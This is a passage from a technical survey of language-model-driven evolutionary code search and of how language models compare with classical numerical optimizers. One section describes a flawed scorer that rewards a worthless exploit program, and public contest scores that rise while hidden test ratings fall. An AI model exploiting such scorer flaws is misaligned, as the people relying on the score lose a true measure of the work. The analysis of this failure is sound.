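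pᵢ = rᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(−α)

The number α sets how greedy the choice is. With four programs, α = 0 gives each a 25% chance. With α = 1, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, and with α = 3 the best program gets 85%. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes hill climbing.

A second rule also favors programs that the loop has used less often as parents. Each program's weight is s/(1 + N), where N is its number of offspring and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score and equals 0.5 at the median. A top program with nine offspring then has a weight of at most 0.1. A median program with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is at least five times as likely to be the next parent. This keeps the loop from using all its edits on one good program that it may have already improved as far as it can.

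A language model may also propose nearly the same program many times, just as gpt-4 kept repeating pairs of numbers in OPRO's regression task. ShinkaEvolve uses novelty rejection to avoid scoring such copies. A separate model turns the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. If the new program's similarity to any program on the island is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This second check matters because changing a single constant can greatly affect the score while barely altering the embedding.

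ShinkaEvolve also decides which language model should write each change. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. ShinkaEvolve adapts a standard solution, UCB1, which in its usual form picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number for that option. A model that the loop has rarely tried gets a large second term, so one bad start doesn't rule it out. The reward for a new program is exp(d) − 1, where d is its improvement over its parent or over the initial program, whichever scored higher. Without an improvement, the reward is zero. An improvement of 1 therefore earns about 16 times as much as an improvement of 0.1, before ShinkaEvolve adjusts for the scale of the scores. Lange and colleagues chose this shape to favour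 models that occasionally make a big advance over models that make many small ones. The bandit is meant to keep the loop from relying on a model that does badly on the problem or has stopped helping.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, chose among models in a simpler way. They used OpenEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, in which no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 60% of the changes at first, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 60% in the third phase, because the cheaper models could design a basic program but were worse at the final improvements. The search produced three grids with as many ones as the best known upper bounds allow, which settles the exact maximum for those sizes. The search cost less than $30 for each size.

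### How much the extra machinery helps

ShinkaEvolve scored fewer than 150 programs before it beat AlphaEvolve's result on one of AlphaEvolve's problems, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Lange and colleagues contrast this with the thousands of programs that earlier systems typically need. Some of the difference may come from the models that propose programs, since ShinkaEvolve can use models from several companies and AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models.

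*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) combines islands with a MAP-Elites grid on each one. Good programs migrate to neighbouring islands, but each island's best program stays there so that it can't take over the others. Some steps use the rank formula with α = 1 to refine good programs, while others choose parents uniformly to explore. If the best score stops rising, CodeEvolve explores more often. In a more controlled comparison, with the same language model and number of scored programs, it found the best solution on six of nine problems, ahead of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Assumpção and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed and found that no single part accounted for its strongest results.

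*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) got strong results with a much simpler setup. It used one island and a grid whose only feature was the score, divided into 150 bands. Preliminary tests with more islands, including some tests with code complexity as a second feature, showed no benefit. One problem was to fit 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This landscape has several peaks, and the search found two quite different packings. Both were better than AlphaEvolve's, whose outer hexagon had a side length of 3.9301, and the better of the two reached 3.9245.

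Diversity still mattered in that experiment, but it came from inside the programs. Each program generated ten starting arrangements, improved them all, kept the best, and then repeatedly disturbed it and improved it again. A candidate that does its own search can get past local optima in the packing problem even if the outer loop has only one island. Whether islands and grids are worth using therefore depends partly on what the user asks the model to write.

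### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, after a private preview that began in 2025. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer provides a working program and a scorer. Google's service sends back modified programs, and the customer runs the scorer and returns the results.

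The payments company Klarna reports that AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of one of the company's largest training pipelines. The announcement doesn't give enough detail for an outsider to check either figure. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as a legacy system.

### Why the score remains the target

Islands, grids and parent-selection rules change which programs reach the next prompt, and novelty rejection changes which ones reach the scorer, but none of them changes S. Each grid cell still keeps its highest-scoring program, and the loop still returns the highest-scoring program overall. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* describes AlphaEvolve as hill climbing on the totals that the customer's scorer calculates.

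Suppose that program 8 in the two-peak example is an exploit. A scorer flaw gives it a score of 10, but its true value is 0. Every other score is accurate. The greedy search that starts from program 2 never finds program 8 and returns a program worth 6. The search with cells finds program 8 after about 24 edits and returns it, although it is worth nothing. By then, program 8 has also replaced any copy of program 7, which was worth 8, because the two share a cell. The ability to cross a valley helps a search reach an exploit on the other side just as much as it helps it reach a better program.

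Diversity slows an exploit's takeover of the search. After a greedy search finds an exploit, it uses the exploit as the parent of every later program until something scores higher. In a grid with four filled cells, the exploit is the parent only a quarter of the time. The archive also keeps the best programs from the other cells, so someone who suspects a flaw can go back to them. But the grid can protect a sound program from an exploit only if the grid's features put the two in different cells. A grid based on program length does this only when the exploit is much shorter or longer than the sound program.

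## Language models against classical optimizers on numerical problems

An archive determines which past candidates a language model sees, but the model must propose the next one. Numerical problems are a demanding test of this step because researchers have spent decades building optimizers for them.

A language model can do well on a numerical problem for three reasons. It may have prior knowledge, such as which learning rates usually suit a neural network. It may learn from the scores of earlier candidates. Or it may have seen the benchmark and its best answers during training. Only the second is search. An experimenter can remove most prior knowledge by hiding what the numbers mean, and can rule out recall by using unpublished problems. Giving two optimizers the same starting points shows which searches better from there.

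### Routes between cities

Yang and colleagues tried OPRO on travelling-salesman problems in which the route had to end where it began. They placed the cities at random, started each search from five random routes, and had the model propose up to eight new routes per step.

They compared the results with two simple heuristics. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion adds one city at a time to a partial route. For each remaining city k, it finds the neighbouring pair of cities on the route, i and j, between which k would add the least distance:

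c(k) = min [d(i, k) + d(k, j) − d(i, j)]

It then adds the city with the largest c(k) where doing so lengthens the route least. The table shows how much longer each method's route was than the shortest possible one, averaged over five problems of each size.

| Cities | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | text-bison | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
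| 15 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 16.0% | 0.2% | 30.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 19.7% | 9.8% | 219.8% | 133.0% | 11.0% |

Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and gpt-4 found the shortest in an average of 9.6 steps, or at most about 77 proposals. It found the shortest route in two of the five 20-city problems and in none of the 50-city problems. Its 50-city routes were still close in length, on average, to those from farthest insertion, while the other two models produced routes more than twice as long as the shortest.

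The methods in this comparison did not have equal budgets. Each heuristic builds a single route from the distances, while OPRO makes many model calls and scores every route it proposes. An exact solver also found the best route for every problem, so a language model is unnecessary for problems of this size. The results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about numerical problems in general. The models they tested handled decimals and long lists of numbers poorly, and did not adapt well when a problem was shifted to a different position. The researchers attributed this to language models processing numbers as text, and suggested giving them external tools for the calculations.

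### Hidden functions

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, tested newer models on problems whose meaning was hidden. Their main classical opponent was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It draws its candidates from a bell-shaped cloud:

x ~ N(m, σ²C)

The vector m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape, including which numbers tend to rise or fall together. After scoring some candidates, CMA-ES moves the centre toward the better ones, stretches the cloud in the directions that led to them, and adjusts its size. In OPRO's regression task, some runs got stuck because the model had to raise w and lower b in the same proposal. If C has a negative covariance between w and b, CMA-ES often makes such changes.

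CMA-ES updates its mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C as results come in, while for a language model only the prompt changes. Redko and colleagues argue that feedback can change the model's input but not how the model interprets it.

The test problems came in four sets. The first had 100 artificial functions of two variables, built from random powers, sines and cosines. The second had 100 physical problems, where the task was to recover two hidden constants from the behaviour of a system such as a spring or a pendulum. The other two sets came from BBOB, a standard public benchmark for black-box optimizers, with 48 problems in two dimensions and 48 in five. Each method could call the scorer 50 times per problem. The prompt gave the model the allowed range, its past proposals and their scores, but not the function.

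Two measures describe how each method moved. Coverage is the area of a circle divided by the area of the search domain. The circle is centred on the average of all the queries and reaches the farthest one. If that query is 0.3 from the centre in a square with sides of 1, coverage is π × 0.3², or 28%. This is only a rough measure, since one distant query can raise it a lot. Straightness is the distance from the first query to the last, divided by the total length of the path between them:

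L = ‖x₅₀ − x₁‖ / Σ ‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖

A path that goes three units right and then four units up has L = 5/7, or 0.71. A straight line has L = 1, and a random walk of 50 queries has about 0.14. The table gives averages for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Problems | Won by the language model | Won by CMA-ES | Coverage, model / CMA-ES | Straightness, model / CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
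| Artificial functions | 82 | 18 | 35% / 45% | 0.62 / 0.16 |
| Physical problems | 40 | 60 | 22% / 71% | 0.68 / 0.17 |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26 | 22 | 26% / 37% | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13 | 35 | 20% / 41% | 0.53 / 0.11 |

The table shows mixed results, though Redko and colleagues summarize them as a loss for language models. The models won easily on the artificial functions. Redko and colleagues attribute this to the functions' many local minima, which let a greedy search do well almost anywhere. It probably also helped that the score to minimize was the absolute value of a function, so wherever the function changes sign, there is a whole curve of perfect answers. The physical problems have isolated optima, which the models' long, nearly straight paths often missed.

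The models were also greedy in a more direct test. Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points with their scores and asked for five more. The next proposal was always close to the best of the ten points, even when the prompt told the model to imitate Bayesian optimization. In their written reasoning, the models described small steps like those of gradient descent.

A tree search that used the same models as proposers and forced them to explore covered 79 to 96% of the domain on average, but it won fewer problems than the plain model in all four sets. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to their settings for the tree search. A longer run didn't help the plain model against CMA-ES either. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES on 12 of the 48 five-dimensional problems after 50 scorer calls, but on only 5 after 100.

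Recall of the benchmark can't explain much of these results, since the models lost badly in five dimensions even though the prompt named BBOB. The main gap in the comparison is that Bayesian optimization, the usual choice for a budget as small as 50 calls, wasn't tested on these problems.

### When the model knows what the numbers mean

Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, ran the same problem with its meaning hidden and then visible, a comparison Redko and colleagues never made. They used hyperparameter tuning, the choice of settings for a machine-learning method. Their system, LLAMBO, uses GPT-3.5 in three parts of Bayesian optimization.

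1. Starting points. Before the first trial, the model suggests five promising settings.
2. Surrogate. The prompt lists past trials as sentences, and the model predicts the score of an untried setting. LLAMBO repeats this with the trials in different orders, then takes the average as its prediction and the spread as its uncertainty.
3. Candidates. The model receives a target score and proposes settings that might reach it. An acquisition function then picks one of them for the next trial.

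The target in the third part depends on the best and worst scores so far. When lower scores are better, it is

s′ = s_best − α(s_worst − s_best)

If the lowest error so far is 0.10 and the highest is 0.30, α = 0.01 sets a target error of 0.098, slightly better than any yet. A more cautious α = −0.2 sets a target of 0.14.

To test the role of prior knowledge, Liu and colleagues removed the task description and replaced names such as "max_depth" with X₁, X₂ and so on. The model saw the same trials and scores, but its predictions became less accurate and its proposed settings got worse. The model's suggested starting points also beat random ones, even when the prompt contained no information about the data, and adding a description improved them further.

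The full LLAMBO system did better on average than four established optimizers over 50 tuning tasks. Every method had 25 trials and started from the same five random points, so the test did not use starting points suggested by the model. LLAMBO's lead was largest early on. It also led on the half of the tasks that used private or newly generated data, which GPT-3.5 could not have seen. Its lead there cannot come from recalling the datasets, though it could come from general knowledge about tuning. But LLAMBO used far more computation per trial than the other optimizers, and its estimates of uncertainty were less reliable than those of a Gaussian process, the standard surrogate.

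Prior knowledge can also lead a model to choose worse settings. Redko and colleagues asked models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for ten input sizes. The models kept choosing the same few settings at every size, even when told directly to optimize for the stated size. For one large input, a kernel with the models' usual 256 threads took 0.167 milliseconds, while one with 1,024 threads took 0.095.

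They then fixed the code and gave gpt-oss-120b and TPE, a classical optimizer, 50 trials each to choose the settings. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimization that models where the good and bad past trials lie and looks for candidates that resemble the good ones. It found the faster settings on 14 of 18 workloads.

Over five rounds of feedback on small versions of the harder kernels, the share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kernels that worked rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that the CUDA and TVM IR tasks differ in form, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of the decline. In TVM IR, the classical search MetaSchedule roughly matched the models on standard input sizes and beat them on 65 to 71% of kernels at the small sizes. MetaSchedule ran with its default settings,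 so the comparison doesn't control for budget.

### Tuning a small language model

Language models have extensive knowledge of how to train neural networks. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a much smaller one. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on this task.

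Each trial trained a model with about 50 million parameters for five minutes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower was better. Most methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, while one agent could rewrite the whole training program. Every method started from a score of about 0.991 and had 24 hours of training time in each of three runs. The time language models spent writing proposals didn't count toward the 24 hours, which gave them an advantage.

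The table shows selected results. Centaur is a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, and SMAC is a form of Bayesian optimization. The last column shows how many trials failed because training ran out of memory.

| Method | Average best score | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
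| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

Three runs are too few to support Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion that even the best code-editing agent falls short of the best classical method. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 0.0002 behind TPE, and the standard deviation between runs was at least 0.0019 for both. The agent also had a much larger space to search, with more possible improvements and more ways to break the program.

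The evidence against language models is stronger from the runs where they could change only the 14 settings. LLAMBO ran out of memory almost as often as random search, even though its prompt included the failed trials. The plain agent took such small steps that it almost never failed, but it barely improved on the starting score and finished behind random search. Both used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test a frontier model alone on the 14 settings, so a stronger one might use the history better.

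Centaur combines the two kinds of optimizer. CMA-ES proposes every candidate, but on 30% of trials the language model receives the proposal, the values of m, σ and C, the five best trials and the latest 20, and can replace the proposed candidate. CMA-ES learns from the result either way. In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also changed two other settings, and the trial set a new best score for that run.

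In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined most closely, though, the model's proposals succeeded less often than those from CMA-ES. The model made 88 of the 275 proposals and found 6 of the 24 improvements, a success rate of about 7%, compared with 10% for CMA-ES. The hybrid may help because the model occasionally moves the search to a region that CMA-ES would not have reached by itself, which would also explain why Centaur's results varied less from run to run.

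When the model chose 80% of the candidates, Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9744 when it chose 10%, almost as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at 30%. These tests used only two runs each, but they suggest that how often the model intervenes matters at least as much as how capable it is.

On the hidden problems of Redko and colleagues, the plain language model won 33 of 100 physical problems against Centaur, only slightly fewer than the 40 it won against CMA-ES. The Centaur hybrid had less to gain there, since the model had almost no information that CMA-ES lacked.

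### A model trained on another optimizer's searches

A language model that has useful knowledge but searches badly can be taught to search. In *SemanticOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on more than 100,000 searches by HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimizer. Half of these came with a written description of an invented problem, such as choosing the lighting for an indoor farm. The model learned to write the next candidate along with the predicted score and uncertainty that a surrogate would supply. Its weights stay fixed during a new search. At each step it proposes two candidates, and ordinary code uses the predictions to choose the one with the higher expected improvement.

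Meindl and colleagues gave every method 25 evaluations on problems from nine benchmarks. A score of 1 means the method found the best possible value, and 0 means it did no better than the median random candidate. The table shows five of the benchmarks and the average over all nine.

| Benchmark | HEBO | Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | GPT-5.4 | SemanticOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil shape | 0.738 | 0.462 | 0.581 | 0.797 |
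| Robot control | 0.933 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.982 |
| Paint mixing | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| Network design (NAS-Bench-201) | 0.803 | 0.956 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| Network training (PD1) | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.944 |
| Average of nine | 0.872 | 0.822 | 0.889 | 0.904 |

Meindl and colleagues made the first three benchmarks themselves. GPT-5.4 lost to HEBO on two of them but was nearly perfect on NAS-Bench-201, whose full results are public. Meindl and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 had memorized some of the answers. The pattern is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it, because the public benchmarks also cover subjects such as neural networks, which a model can know a lot about without remembering any particular table of results.

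In a second experiment, Meindl and colleagues separated the effect of the starting points from that of the search. They took benchmarks on which GPT-5.4 had beaten SemanticOpt and gave SemanticOpt the same five starting points that GPT-5.4 had chosen. SemanticOpt was then ahead after 25 evaluations. GPT-5.4's advantage had therefore come from its starting points, which it could have known from general experience or from the benchmark itself.

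HEBO did as well as SemanticOpt on PD1 when it also received GPT-5.4's starting points. This combination, in which a language model suggests the first few candidates and Bayesian optimization chooses the rest, is much simpler than SemanticOpt. On that benchmark, fine-tuning had made the model's search as good as a good classical optimizer's, but no better. SemanticOpt has a clearer advantage when useful information is available as text. It improved when the prompt included a summary of a relevant chemistry paper or examples of earlier cookie recipes, neither of which HEBO can read.

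### A model that writes the optimizer

A language model can also write the program that does the numerical search instead of searching itself. *LLaMEA-BO* (Li, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to evolve complete Bayesian optimizers in Python. The model starts from a working template and writes new programs by revising one earlier program or combining two. Each program's score depends on how quickly it finds good values on ten of the 24 BBOB functions, with 100 evaluations per function in five dimensions.

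The best programs beat established Bayesian optimizers on 19 of the 24 functions in five dimensions. The search had used ten of those functions to select the programs, so the results on those ten are not independent evidence. At least nine of the 19 wins were on the other 14 functions. Li and colleagues report that the programs also did well in higher dimensions and on separate machine-learning tasks.

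The final comparison gives every optimizer the same number of function evaluations, but it leaves out the computation used to find the program. One search can write and test 100 programs, which takes at least 100,000 evaluations if they all run to the end. That makes sense when the test functions are quick to evaluate and people will reuse the optimizer many times, since the finished program needs no further calls to the language model. It would make no sense for a single problem that is slow to evaluate.

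Here the candidate is an optimizer, and its score can also be wrong. Some BBOB functions have their best points near the centre of the search domain, so an optimizer could score well on them just by looking there first. Li and colleagues left such functions out of the ten that guided the search for optimizers.

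## What feeding back past candidates adds over sampling afresh

A loop that scores 2,000 programs has also drawn 2,000 samples from a strong language model. The best of that many samples can be very good even if none of them built on another. Suppose a program written from a plain task description reaches some target score with probability p. The chance that at least one of k independent programs reaches it is

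1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each program has a probability p = 0.1% of reaching the target, 2,000 programs sampled afresh have an 86% chance of including one that does. Feedback has to improve on that chance with the same budget. Seeing earlier candidates may raise p as the run goes on, but including them makes the prompt longer, so the same money buys fewer attempts.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler searches. One is independent sampling from a plain task description. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, adds feedback:

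1. The model writes 20 programs from the task description alone, and ordinary code runs them.
2. For each new program, the code picks three programs at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. It adds them and their scores to the prompt.
3. The model writes 20 new programs this way, and the process continues for ten generations.
4. The search starts again from scratch, for six trials in all, and returns the best program from any of them.

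Step 2 chooses programs at random, regardless of score, so a poor program is as likely to reach the next prompt as a good one. The model can still see the scores. This baseline therefore tests feedback without the score-based selection that makes a search a hill climb.

The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, which uses islands, weighted choice of parents and novelty rejection. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so the models could not have memorized them. The nine problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper, and its results are included for reference.

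| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
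| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Comparing the two baselines better isolates the effect of feedback. Conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling on four problems, worse on two and equally well on three. Feedback seems to have helped a little, while ShinkaEvolve's extra components made no clear difference at this budget.

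ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, and such runs vary a lot. When Assumpção and colleagues ran it three times on the 26-circle problem with a different model, the best run reached 2.616 but the average was 2.476. That gap is far larger than any difference in the circle-packing row above. The number of runs can also change which system looks better. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. AdaEvolve had the best expected score from a single run, but EvoX had the best result over all 40.

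Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten programming-contest problems. Each method wrote 50 programs, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the problems. Feedback mattered more in ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. First drafts almost never ran without errors, so even the "independent" baseline had to debug each program until it worked.

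### Hints, formulations and noisy tests

Part of a system's apparent skill at searching can come from its prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, a hint to put larger circles near the middle, and the name of a suitable numerical solver. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but the hints probably helped ShinkaEvolve set its record in fewer than 150 programs.

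The same hints made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and conditioned sampling fell from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, which differ from the baselines' mistakes. An exact function for computing the circles' radii did help independent sampling, which then found ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 samples.

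How a person sets up the problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both become permanently non-negative. AlphaEvolve wrote each candidate function as a weighted sum of four fixed terms and searched for the weights, which improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

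The tie on the original version is therefore weak evidence against feedback. With so few numbers to choose, every method reached the limit of what four terms can express, so a better search could not have scored higher. The same thing happened when Gideoni and colleagues limited the radius of the packed circles to 0.1, where all three methods found a total of 2.514.

A noisy score can also hide any benefit from feedback. In another experiment, each candidate was an agent design, a program that answers competition math questions with up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano. The searches scored each design on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME competition, asked three times each, and the final test used questions from 2025. All the designs from the searches scored more than ten percentage points lower on the final test than during the search. A majority vote, which asks the model the same question five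 or ten times and takes the most common answer, dropped only about five points and beat all of them on the test.

The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that would have affected the majority vote too. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the 2024 evaluation ten times, the selected designs scored lower than they had during the search, so they had been selected partly by luck. A run of ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating a run of the design from independent sampling. A hill climb on such a score can follow noise from one candidate to the next, but independent sampling has the same problem because it also picks its winner by score. When the most promising designs were retested on more questions, independent sampling yielded one that did about as well as a ten-way majority vote.

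### What a run spends its budget on

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected the programs, prompts and scores from 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace, which records how each loop reached its final score. They also built EvoReplay, a set of tools for rerunning parts of those searches under changed conditions. The runs used five language models and four evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with 100 iterations per run. The study didn't include independent sampling for comparison, so the data show how loops use their budget but not whether sampling afresh would have been a better use of it.

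Most programs in a run were not ancestors of the final best one. The chain of edits from the starting program to the best one had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues treat these short chains as a sign of wasted budget, but they are partly a result of branching itself. If each new program were an edit of a randomly chosen earlier one, the hundredth program would on average be only about five edits from the start.

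The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were less common, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. A language model labeled the edits by type, and its labels agreed well overall with a person's on 200 edits.

The loops also kept undoing their own changes. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines that the same chain of programs had deleted, usually about five iterations before. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then removed and restored 0.99992 a second time. As with OPRO's limited list, a model may retry what the search has dropped when the prompt leaves it out.

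The 30% figure probably overstates the waste. The paper's main text describes it as exact repeats, but according to its appendix, the figure also includes comments, blank space and lines that differ only in their numbers. Some repeats may also be useful, because a setting that failed in one version of a program can work after other parts change. The share of repeats grew during 118 of the 121 runs, but the stock of deleted lines that a new line could match also grows during a run.

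Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a breakthrough was luck. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score and sent the prompt behind each one to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, but almost none were the same as the original, and their median score was 0.76 of the original's. Each prompt could therefore produce many different working programs, and the breakthrough was usually one of the better ones.

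The 0.76 is harder to interpret as a measure of feedback. If the parent program scored 0.90 and the breakthrough scored 1.00, a replay at 0.76 would be worse than leaving the parent unchanged. Measuring what the past programs contributed would also require sampling from a prompt without them.

Tests with Bayesian optimization gave clearer evidence about what the later part of a run adds. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out a few numbers worth tuning, typically six. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings of those numbers and left the rest of the program unchanged. This improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. For 15 of them, the tuned program was also compared with the full run's best score, and it matched or beat that score in 13 cases. In one Heilbronn run, the loop finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program from the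 same run reached 0.886.

Much of the late hill climbing on these tasks was therefore numerical tuning, which a classical optimizer can do with 24 scorer calls and one model call. But the optimizer started from programs that the loop had already improved, so the result doesn't show whether tuning a fresh sample would have worked as well.

On the contest problems, a higher score during the search did not always mean a better program. The loops optimized a public score, and Pelleriti and colleagues then used hidden tests to rescore 30 combinations of system and problem. In nine of them, the public score had risen but the hidden rating fell, in three cases by more than 200 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Independent samples selected on the public score would run a similar risk, so these reversals are evidence more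 about that score than about feeding back past candidates.

### Problems that reward successive improvement

Feedback helps most when a good solution needs several improvements in a row. Suppose it needs three, each with a 1% chance per attempt. An independent sample has to get all three right at once, which happens about once in a million attempts. A hill climb that can keep each improvement needs about 300 attempts on average. This works only if each improvement raises the score, because the search uses the score to select which candidates to keep.

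Gideoni and colleagues expected the kissing number problem to be of this kind. The goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Language models often try to write down the positions directly, and their first answers usually don't extend known constructions. Gideoni and colleagues designed conditioned sampling with such problems in mind, but it reached only 438, the same as independent sampling. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from feedback. Conditioned sampling may also have done poorly partly because it chooses past programs at random, which doesn't reliably keep the best one.

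Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a loop that keeps the best program found so far. Each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, and the highest-scoring edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as high. The loop has no archive and no rule for diversity. The comparison method makes the same number of model calls but always edits the original program, so the two methods differ only in whether improvements carry over to the next round.

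On circle packing, only versions of the hill climb reached the top score. The best run needed 14 rounds of 512 edits and set a record among published methods by less than a hundred-millionth. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the best edits of the original program scored well on average, but no run of that method matched the hill climb's best run. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Each method had only three runs, and each problem used a different language model, so differences between problems could partly reflect the models. Even so, keeping the best program was enough to beat repeated edits of the original on two of the three problems. Beck and colleagues also tried several additions to increase diversity or combine solutions, and found them unnecessary.

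Other recent comparisons also favour feedback:

- Assumpção and colleagues compared their full system with repeated use of its first prompt and starting program. The full system did better on average on every benchmark, and on the problem of packing 32 circles it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve.
- *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws.
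- *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a search for better ways to train a small language model. GPT-5 proposed 80 ideas per round, and from the second round on, the search with feedback was ahead of the same number of independent ideas.

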